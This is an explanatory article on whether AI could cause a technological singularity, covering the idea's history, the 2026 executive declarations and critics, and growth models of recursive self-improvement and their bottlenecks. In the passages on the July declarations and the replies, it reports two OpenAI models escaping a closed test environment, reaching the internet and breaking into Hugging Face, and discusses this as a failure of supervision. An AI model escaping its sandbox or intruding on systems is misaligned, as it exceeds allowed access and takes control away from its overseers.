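# Could artificial intelligence bring about a technological singularity? The timeline and the social adoption it would require

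## What a singularity is and what is claimed about AI

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technical progress becomes too fast for people to predict or control. Most people who expect one think artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it. They argue that engineers will eventually build machines that are better than people at intellectual work, and that these machines could then design even better ones, because designing machines is intellectual work. In 2026 several leaders of AI companies said that the singularity had begun, while other researchers said that it had not. They often meant different things by the word, which has gained several meanings since the 1950s, and a person can accept one of these while rejecting the rest.

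### Where the idea came from

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technology comes from a conversation that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in his 1958 tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann. They had discussed how technology kept accelerating, as if toward "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, such as a finite date at which a growing quantity becomes infinite. Von Neumann was apparently using the word more loosely. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium, and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, without superhuman minds.

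In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design a better machine than people can. Its successor could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

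Later writers call this feedback process recursive self-improvement, where AI contributes to building more capable AI, with or without human help. If the feedback is strong enough, it leads to an intelligence explosion, a run of ever faster gains. Good's argument gives a reason to expect each cycle to produce a better machine, but not to expect the cycles to get shorter or the improvements to stay large. That depends on how fast the design problems get harder, which has to be worked out with mathematics and measurement.

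Vinge adopted Good's mechanism but drew a different conclusion from it, that our models of the world would stop working. He called this point a singularity and compared the change to the rise of humans among the animals. Natural selection tests an invention through the survival or death of the animals that have it, whereas humans can run the test in their heads, often thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such tests faster still would open a period as different from human history as human history is from animal life. He thought science-fiction writers had felt the effect first, because they tried to extrapolate carefully and met "an opaque wall across the future". Superhuman intelligence is essential to his meaning of the term. Without it, he wrote, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

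The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a general audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and returned to it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He argues from trends that technological progress speeds up further progress. According to a summary on the online forum LessWrong, there were more technological revolutions in the last 200 years than in the 20,000 before them. If the rate of change rises smoothly, a forecaster can extrapolate it, and Kurzweil dated the merging of human and machine intelligence to around 2045. An exponential curve keeps getting steeper but never becomes infinite, so it has no mathematical singularity and no special point. Readers differ over what Kurzweil meant. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, the reporter Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) takes him to predict an unmistakable break, after which technology becomes entirely unpredictable.

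Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI and founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted these ideas into three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good and Yudkowsky himself). In their modest forms, the schools make claims that support one another: that change is speeding up, that minds better than ours would make the future very strange, and that better minds would build still better ones.

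The strong forms of these claims conflict. Suppose someone predicts what computers will do in 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If Vinge's strong claim is right, no such forecast is possible, because the forecaster would have to be as clever as the minds that will shape 2099. If the strong form of the intelligence explosion is right, the forecast will greatly underestimate progress, which will speed up once AIs running at the speed of chips do the research. Yudkowsky complained that people mash the schools together into "Singularity paste". Decades of smooth growth support Kurzweil's view, but if the same curve continued after AI had taken over most AI research, that would count against an intelligence explosion.

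### Why AI is the usual candidate

Vinge described four routes to greater-than-human intelligence, and he did not think AI was the easiest. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network and its users might "wake up" together as a superhuman intelligence. A person and a computer might become so closely linked that the pair counts as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain.

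He grouped networks and interfaces under the name intelligence amplification and guessed that it was much easier to achieve than pure AI. He reasoned that the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans, and that adding to a working mind should be simpler than finding out what a mind is and then building one. He made modest suggestions, including mixed teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments, network access away from the desk, and better software for group work. He thought the internet was progressing fastest of everything on his list.

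Vinge's own figures for brain interfaces show how difficult the more ambitious versions would be. A link of 100 bits per second would help a stroke patient who otherwise has to pick words from a menu. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but surgeons would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and precisely place an enormous web of electrodes. Adding a new channel to those the brain already has would be harder still. Vinge suggested having the electrodes in place while the brain forms, starting with animal embryos. Such an experiment would take as long as the animal takes to grow up. In people, each round of improvement would take around two decades before anyone could judge the result or ask the improved person to design the next round.

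Software does not have this delay, because its generation time, the time between one AI system and the better one it helps to build, does not depend on anyone growing up. In a lecture published as *Import AI 477*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that there is one of him and that he needed almost 40 years to gain the experience to give the speech. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file. Its owner can run many copies at once, and each copy starts with everything the original learned. The owner can also run it faster on better chips. Vinge thought that speed alone would matter a great deal, but he doubted that it was enough. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight.

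The third property is that software can work on its own design. Muehlhauser (2012) recounts that the philosopher David Chalmers tied the intelligence explosion to an "extendible method", a way of making intelligence that its makers can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children is a way of making intelligence, but not an extendible one. Writing and training programs looks much more extendible, and programming is among the things that AI systems do best. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research group Forethought, separates three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. Forethought expects AI to take over the software loop first. That loop also has the shortest delays, since each cycle takes about as long as training a new model, while the production loop is delayed by the need to build new factories.

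Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, in the University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026), accept that AI models generate training data, tune prompts and write code for the software around them. But they point out that a model never edits its own weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour) as it runs, and that every improvement still happens inside a process that people started. They are right, and this means present systems can't rewrite themselves overnight, but it leaves open how fast AI can improve with people involved. A researcher who gets much more done with an AI assistant is close to what Vinge meant by intelligence amplification, so the route he thought easier has partly merged with the one he thought harder.

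### The claim in three steps

The claim that AI will bring about a singularity depends on three steps, and any one could fail even if the others hold. First, people have to develop sufficiently capable AI. Second, that AI has to accelerate further progress, in AI research and then in science and technology more broadly. Third, society has to adopt it widely enough for its effects to extend beyond the laboratories.

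Vinge himself described how the singularity might not happen. If brains turned out to compute far more than most people believed, or if machines could not think at all, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because nobody would be able to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. People would then have very powerful machines that never became intelligent.

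Progress might not accelerate even with capable machines. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work, might still have to wait for experiments to finish or for chips to be made. Steps like these are called bottlenecks, because AI does not speed them up and they limit the speed of the whole process. The difference between AGI and a singularity is easy to miss in the news. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said he believed AGI had effectively been achieved. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". The two remarks are consistent, because someone can believe that capable AI has arrived without expecting it to lead to runaway progress.

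The classic authors say least about adoption. Good describes an explosion among machines, and his argument does not depend on hospitals or tax offices using them. Von Neumann's remark was about human affairs, so an explosion confined to a few laboratories would not yet fit it. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) points out that companies must redesign their workflows, governments must develop expertise, and workers must decide when to trust systems that change faster than institutions can evaluate them. Transforming daily life could therefore take far longer than the explosion in the laboratories.

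Different evidence bears on each step. Evidence about arrival comes from tests of what AI systems can do and forecasts by people who study them. Evidence about acceleration comes from mathematical models of research and economic growth, the long record of past growth, and measurements of the share of AI research that AI now does. Evidence about adoption comes from the history of earlier technologies, experiments on people at work, statistics on use and productivity, opinion polls, laws, and the supply of chips and electricity. Evidence for one step is a poor guide to another. For example, a system that solves a hard mathematical problem may go unused in most firms, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users may contribute nothing to the design of its successor.

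### The declarations of 2026

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, made the most cautious of the year's statements. Speaking after Google's developer conference on 20 May, he said that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", a claim that it was near. According to the journalist Harsh Shivam in *AI singularity explained*, Hassabis described current progress in AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, as a dress rehearsal.

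The July statements went further. They came after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 22 July Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances that included the break-in. Axios reported that he had been making the same argument since January. He soon added that AI was "already superhuman at many things". That is a much lower bar than Good's, which requires a machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity.

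Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on the *Relentless* podcast, published on 25 July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He expected it to be "hugely positive". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) described the singularity as the point at which the technology can improve itself and set off progress that people may struggle to control.

Altman's own writing is more careful. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "the takeoff has started", meaning that scientists were using AI tools to do AI research faster and that the tools would help them find the next advances. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and explicitly distinguished it from an AI system updating its own code with complete autonomy. He expected wonders to become routine and people to adapt. In the most important ways, he wrote, the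 2030s may not be wildly different, though in other important ways they will be. He said the singularity "happens bit by bit", on a curve that always looks vertical when we look ahead and flat when we look back.

Yudkowsky's complaint that different ideas of the singularity get mashed into a paste applies well to Altman, who took the event horizon from Vinge, the takeoff and self-improvement from Good's line of thought, and the smooth exponential from Kurzweil. The smooth exponential is hard to reconcile with Altman's podcast remark. If the curve looks the same from every point, it gives no reason to single out one moment as the singularity, and a person could have announced it just as well in 2015. Quiroz-Gutierrez noticed that, on Altman's version, each new capability can therefore serve as another sign that the transformation has arrived.

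Clark made the most developed case in his Per Jacobsson lecture on 17 October, at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He defined the singularity as a future in which AI speeds up scientific and technical progress so drastically that humans find it hard to keep up, and he said that 2026 had produced convincing evidence that it "has now begun". He pointed to proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. He also said that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. His economic argument was that countries have employed more and more researchers for half a century while each researcher became less productive, and he thinks AI can reverse this decline.

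His examples support a narrower conclusion than his headline. They show that AI contributes to research at the frontier, which is new and important. Showing that science as a whole has accelerated would require measuring its rate of progress, and Clark placed that speed-up in "the coming years". He quoted Vinge in support, but his definition omits the condition that opens Vinge's sentence, that greater-than-human intelligence drives the progress. He also did not claim that AI had begun to design its own successors unaided. In June, in a conversation that Wisdom of Crowds recorded, he had still placed that step, recursive self-improvement, in the future and named 2028 when pressed. His October declaration is therefore best read as describing the early part of an acceleration, with Good's closed loop still to come.

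### The replies

When reporters asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, whether the singularity had come, he replied, "No, and nor does Altman", meaning that Altman does not believe it either. Shivam reports that Russell pointed to Altman's own, more distant forecast that AI might carry out a "significant fraction" of his company's research by March 2028. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who teaches in Louisville and writes on the dangers of AI, said that rapid progress "is not itself the singularity". Both men were using the word in roughly Good's sense. In that sense they are right, and the declarations hardly contradict them. Altman disclaims full self-improvement in his essay, and Axios, though largely sympathetic to the declarations, notes that humans still select the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

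The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about superintelligence for decades, instead used Vinge's image of a black hole. Someone who falls into a large black hole crosses the event horizon without noticing, but can't get back out. Humanity might likewise be unable to tell from the inside when it has crossed. Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current systems but thought they lacked continual learning, the ability to keep what they learn on the job. The Week quotes his comparison of using them to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is always the first day. If nobody can notice the crossing, Altman cannot know that it has happened, and skeptics cannot rule it out because daily life looks ordinary.

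The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, objected that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined what they meant. That was fair to the July remarks but less fair to Clark, who later gave a loose definition. Marcus then tried several meanings and found that none applied. He argued that technological growth has not escaped human control, because people could switch the systems off and refrain mainly out of greed. He also argued that the promised age of abundance has not come, and that employers who boast of replacing staff with AI later rehire people quietly, which he calls the Klarna effect. He doubts there will ever be a single moment that later generations call the singularity, and if there is, he does not expect it this decade.

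Marcus's points about abundance and rehiring concern adoption, while Clark's evidence concerns research. Both could be accurate, since AI could be helping to prove theorems while firms struggle to run a help desk with it. They contradict each other only if the singularity must have shown up in ordinary economic life, which Marcus requires in those passages and Clark does not.

The argument about control has more substance, and it centred on the Hugging Face incident. James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, agreed with Altman and took the break-in to show that AI had already "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that losing control would be only part of a singularity. The systems would also have to set their own goals and sustain themselves, and these models were pursuing a task that people had assigned. He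 added that OpenAI could still shut them down. That is true, but the ability was of limited use until OpenAI knew that its agent was responsible. TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and that OpenAI identified its own agent only days later. The incident is good evidence that supervision failed for a time, but the agent built no successor, so it is weak support for the claim that technology is running away.

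People who agree on a definition can still disagree about whether AI meets it. TechCentral put the question to two South African experts who both apply the same test, which is whether AI now improves AI. Steven Boykey Sidley, a partner at the firm Bridge Capital, says it does, and that Claude, Anthropic's model, will design and write the next version of Claude with human oversight "only at the edges". Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, accepts the test but disagrees that AI meets it. Their disagreement is about facts, specifically how much of the work of building the next model the current one does, and how much that speeds up the work.

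## Theory: how AI could speed up its own development

The theory of self-improving AI grew out of a short argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. That claim is too strong, because if the design problems get harder faster than the designers get better, the gains shrink from one machine to the next and the process stops. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have since tried to work out when the gains would grow instead.

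### Chalmers's version of the argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, split Good's argument into three premises. The first is that there will be human-level AI within centuries. The second is that if there is human-level AI, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person will follow within decades. The third is that if there is AI of that kind, superintelligence will follow within further decades. By superintelligence he means AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

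Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. He argues that the brain is a machine, and that engineers can in principle simulate any machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do so much faster. The second premise depends on an extendible method of creating AI, such as writing or training programs. Copying a brain neuron by neuron is not extendible, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent, so he expects brain emulation to help only indirectly.

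Chalmers's conclusion holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war might set technology back enormously, or people might decide that a singularity would be bad and block the research. He does not count everything that could prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion almost trivially true. A treaty banning the research would be a defeater, but if each generation of AI found the next one too hard to design, the argument would be wrong. A forecast therefore also requires an estimate of how likely defeaters are.

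The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and in particular on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He explains that the thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish. For example, a 10% gain in one generation might produce only a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21%, no matter how many generations followed.

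Chalmers defends a weaker version of the thesis. He argues that it needs to hold for only one type of AI and a limited number of rounds of improvement, say a hundred, as long as those rounds add up to superintelligence. This is a fair answer to the objection that nothing grows forever. But it gives no reason to think that the thesis holds over the next few rounds, and nobody can establish that by reasoning alone.

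Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single measurable thing. It requires only some ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming. Other abilities then grow only to the extent that they are correlated with it. He finds such a correlation more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. So an explosion in programming ability might bring much of what people hope for or fear from AI, or little of it.

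### A growth equation

To find out whether the gains grow or shrink, later writers expressed the feedback as an equation. Let A be some measure of AI capability. The standard form is

dA/dt = k·A^r

The left side is the speed at which A increases. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r sets how strongly the present level of A affects that speed. If A doubles, the speed rises by a factor of 2^r, which is about 1.4 when r is 0.5, exactly 2 when r is 1, and about 2.8 when r is 1.5.

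When r is below 1, the speed rises proportionally less than A, so A keeps growing but by a smaller percentage each year. When r equals 1, the speed rises in proportion to A, and growth is exponential, at a constant percentage each year. When r is above 1, the percentage keeps rising, and in this equation A becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a mathematical singularity. If A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year, all three cases begin by growing at half a unit a year and then diverge.

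| Years elapsed | A if r = 0.5 | A if r = 1 | A if r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 64 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

In the last column, A quadruples in the first two years, again in the following year, and again in the six months after that. Each quadrupling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into four years. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives a general formula for the latest possible date. When A starts at 1, the formula is 1/(k·(r − 1)), which for the example is 1/(0.5 × 0.5), or four years. If r were 1.1 instead of 1.5, it would give 20 years, so a small error in r changes the answer a great deal.

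Few people, if any, believe that a real quantity like this would become infinite, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone working in the field does. Researchers expect the equation to stop fitting before the date when it gives an infinite value, just as exponential population growth stops when the food runs out. The equation could still be useful if it fitted well while capability rose by several orders of magnitude.

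### What determines r

Economists have a standard way to describe how research produces new ideas, and Ord shows how to get r from it. It goes back to Charles Jones, who proposed in 1995 that

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating work or getting in one another's way. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β, which is greater than 0, reflects how ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. When the number of researchers stays constant, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so percentage growth slows. This is the decline in research productivity that Clark described in his lecture.

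AI changes the calculation if it can do the research. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. The amount of AI labour is then the computing power multiplied by A, so every gain in efficiency also adds researchers. If computing power is fixed, L grows in proportion to A. Putting this into Jones's equation raises A to the power λ a further time, which gives

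r = 1 + λ − β

So r is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, r is 1.2 and growth accelerates. If β is 0.8, r is 0.8 and growth slows even though AI does all the research, so full automation of AI research does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. Ord adds that this kind of equation describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour, since A measures efficiency. It might understate what could happen, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent, but he thinks a proper model of an *intelligence* explosion is still missing.

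The historical evidence on these exponents is thin. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) surveys it. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the exponent on A is well below 1 when researchers are held constant. *Estimating Idea Production* (Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, 2024) and *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) examine software and AI algorithms, where the estimates also stay below 1 unless another feedback is added. AI labour is such a feedback, so these results do not rule out an explosion. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, 2026) extends the theory to networks of technologies that improve one another and derives the general condition under which such a network accelerates.

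A simpler check compares how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In Jones's equation, when progress is steady, the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort equals λ/β. Cunningham and colleagues take both to have roughly tripled each year, which makes the ratio 1. In that case λ would equal β and r would be 1, the boundary value. But published estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5 times a year for small models to ten times a year for the whole process of building a model. If effort still triples each year, the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1. These estimates also concern the computing power needed to train a model, whereas Ord's equation uses the power needed to run one, and the two may improve at different rates. Present data therefore cannot establish whether r would be above or below 1.

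### Why feedback in rounds changes the result

Ord's main objection applies even if r is above 1. The equation treats the feedback as continuous, as if every small improvement immediately helped produce the next. In practice, a laboratory has to develop a new method, train a model with it and put the model to work before the improvement can contribute to further research. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second long, because the sound has to cross the room each time. People rarely notice such short steps, but for AI the length of a step, called the generation time, can be months or years.

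In the example with r at 1.5, suppose that improvements arrive once a year, so that A increases by 0.5·A^1.5 each year. After four years, when the continuous version had become infinite, A is about 8.8. After six years it is about 72. The percentage gain still gets bigger every year, so growth is faster than exponential, but A never becomes infinite. As long as the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit between two dates, and each round adds a finite amount, however large.

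A mathematical singularity therefore requires generation times that shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AI systems take over doubling the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. These systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... is 4, so infinitely many doublings would be complete within four years.

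Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. The effect would be most dramatic if they happened together. If each new machine were twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within the four years.

Shortening each round of improvement is not enough to produce a singularity. If successive rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time still grows without limit, though slowly. Ord shows that on this schedule, where round n takes 1/n of a year, there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If round n instead takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 of a year, there is a singularity even if round n adds only 1/n to A. The improvements can be any size as long as they eventually add up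 to more than any finite amount.

When AI improves in rounds, the normal result is growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity. This requires only that the gain per round rise more than in proportion to A, whereas a singularity also requires the rounds to become arbitrarily short. In the continuous equation with a fixed exponent r, all faster-than-exponential growth ends in a singularity. Ord found exceptions by trying other formulas, though they occupy a narrow range. If dA/dt equals A·log A, for example, A grows as an exponential of an exponential without ever reaching infinity. Kurzweil had preferred this formula because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge.

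Suppose a measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. Ord points out that if this pattern continued, the measure would still be finite on every future date. An economist who knew only the standard equation might instead conclude that a singularity was coming.

Real generation times probably have a minimum. Redesigning the software that surrounds a model and feeds it tasks can take seconds, but this changes only a small part of the system. Ord expects such improvements to run out quickly unless the model changes too. Better pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, takes months. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. AI might shorten each of these times considerably without bringing any close to zero.

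Ord therefore sketches an explosion in phases. Capability first grows exponentially at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over the work, the rounds of improvement get shorter and growth accelerates. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, capability levels off, possibly well below the highest intelligence that physics allows, because of the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data.

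Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar speed limit with a different model. He defines a number that resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic: the extra research productivity that an improvement brings, once it has gone through the whole development process, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. When this number is above 1, small improvements multiply from cycle to cycle. More computing power or staff can increase the work done in each cycle, but in his model a gain can multiply by at most this number per cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the limit is a factor of 2.25 a year.

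These results make a mathematical singularity unlikely, but they give little reason to worry less about losing control of AI. Ord says that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would arrive every year. That could be a singularity in the ordinary sense, though not in the mathematical one.

### When the loop would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues are economists at several universities and at METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. They ask under what conditions AI progress would accelerate in a self-sustaining way, meaning that it would keep speeding up even though human labour, computing power and other outside inputs had stopped growing. They do not consider whether progress would become infinite. Their answer uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another.

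Their basic model has two feedback loops. Better algorithms can directly make the next discoveries easier or harder. They also produce more capable AI, which helps discover more algorithms. The strength of each loop is the product of the elasticities along it. The sum of these strengths is the percentage by which a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency changes the speed of further discovery. If the sum is greater than 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

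Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1% gain in efficiency directly speeds up further discovery by 0.3%. It also raises AI capability by 2%, and each 1% increase in capability speeds up discovery by 0.4%. The loop through AI capability then has a strength of 2 × 0.4, or 0.8. Adding the direct effect gives 1.1, just enough to keep progress from slowing without more staff or computing power. If AI were half as useful to researchers, the total would be 0.7, and progress would slow unless people added more of either.

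The threshold is the same as r = 1 in the growth equation, but it does not assume a fixed exponent. The elasticities can change over time, so an acceleration that sustains itself today may stop doing so later. The condition also does not require AI to do all the work. A laboratory full of people could in principle meet it, and full automation does not guarantee it. Burtsev makes the same point about organisations. For him, the important quantity is the share of AI's contributions that survives testing and gets into the next model. A team that checks and adopts AI's suggestions efficiently can have a high share while people remain closely involved.

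He also shows that the feedback loop may span more than one company. Laboratories copy one another's methods, hire one another's staff and use the same tools, so improvements can multiply across the field even if no single laboratory has a strong enough loop of its own.

### How close the loop is to the threshold

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from the results of many tests. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research effort has also tripled. Based on how the index rises with computing power, tripling efficiency adds about seven points. For AI to replace the growth in staff and computing power, a seven-point gain would have to triple research effort by itself, which is roughly 15% more effort per point.

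Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Under these assumptions, Anthropic would have reached self-sustaining acceleration if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15% more productive.

The estimate of how much each point speeds up engineers is based on the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent. There was then no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a survey Anthropic published in 2026, its staff estimated their own speed-up at about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

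Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, because it relies on people's reports about their own work. Even a correct figure would probably exaggerate the effect on research as a whole, since labour is only one of the things research needs. Both considerations put the true value below 9%.

The threshold is at least as uncertain. It depends on the assumption that efficiency triples each year. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest published estimate, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, and 9% would be enough. If it grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, the threshold rises to about 18%. The threshold also depends on the assumption that better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more computing power, which may be wrong. And the economists say they have almost no evidence on the central quantity, the effect of AI capability on research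 effort. Their calculation gives some reason to think that the loop had not sustained itself on average since early 2025, but it doesn't support much stronger conclusions.

An average also hides any change within the period, and AI's contribution appears to have grown. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 increased research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power spent running coding AI grew a hundredfold in six months. If AI was almost useless to engineers at the start of the period and quite useful by the end, the most recent points on the index have probably been worth more than the average. The economists therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

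Better measurements would help only up to a point. Ord shows that without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, no measurement over a limited range can prove or exclude a later singularity, because slow growth can be followed by very fast growth. He counts an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for a singularity. Burtsev warns that the loop could cross the threshold well before anyone sees progress speed up, and that fast progress can come from more money and chips alone.

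Laboratories could usefully report how much each new model contributes to developing the next, and how their research budgets are divided between people, experiments and running AI. Ord also suggests that they report their generation times.

### Bottlenecks and the critics

An elasticity that is high today can fall when another input, most obviously human labour, becomes scarce. If AI did nine tenths of a research project instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would take a tenth as long. A more capable AI would not speed it up further until it could take over some of the remaining human work. Current systems may lack what researchers call taste, the sense of which problems and results are worth pursuing.

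Experiments are harder to avoid, because even an excellent researcher needs computing power to test an idea. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that experiments took about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. It is still unclear how far more labour can make up for fewer experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of the economists, had earlier tried to estimate this from changes in prices, but their results were inconclusive. AI labour also runs on chips, so it may compete with experiments for computing power.

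The computing power available for training could also limit progress. Research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues suggests that many algorithmic improvements help large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough computing power to use them. In that case, if computing power stopped growing, capability would eventually stop growing too, however good the algorithms that automated researchers produced. This is a serious problem for the formula r = 1 + λ − β, because Ord derived it for fixed computing power, but the historical record of algorithmic progress comes from years when computing power rose steeply.

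Researchers disagree about whether algorithmic progress comes mainly from better data or from better use of existing data. Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering of training texts and costly material for later stages of training. Anson Ho and colleagues concluded that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the data they have, in which case a shortage of data would matter less. Developers can probably benefit from filtering texts well only once, but AI may be able to help design the practice tasks on which newer models train.

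AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose a model needs two kinds of computation that cost the same amount, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by about half, then stays there until someone improves the other kind. Similarly, a program that already runs at 50% of the highest possible efficiency can become at most twice as fast. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the easily improved parts can't be improved much further.

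An economic feedback loop works against these limits. More capable AI earns its developers more revenue and attracts more investment, which pays for chips, data and staff. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a larger version of their model, where it can help push the total over the threshold. They left it out of the calibration, partly because such loops are slower.

Older criticisms are often claims about one of these quantities. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that a "complexity brake" slows science, because the more deeply researchers understand a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theory they need for the next step. Kurzweil replied that the brain's design can't be endlessly complicated, because the genome, which holds the instructions for building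 it, contains a limited amount of information. Both sides were thinking mainly of AI that imitates the brain. Current AI comes from training, and its developers have made rapid progress without deeply understanding how brains, or even their own models, work.

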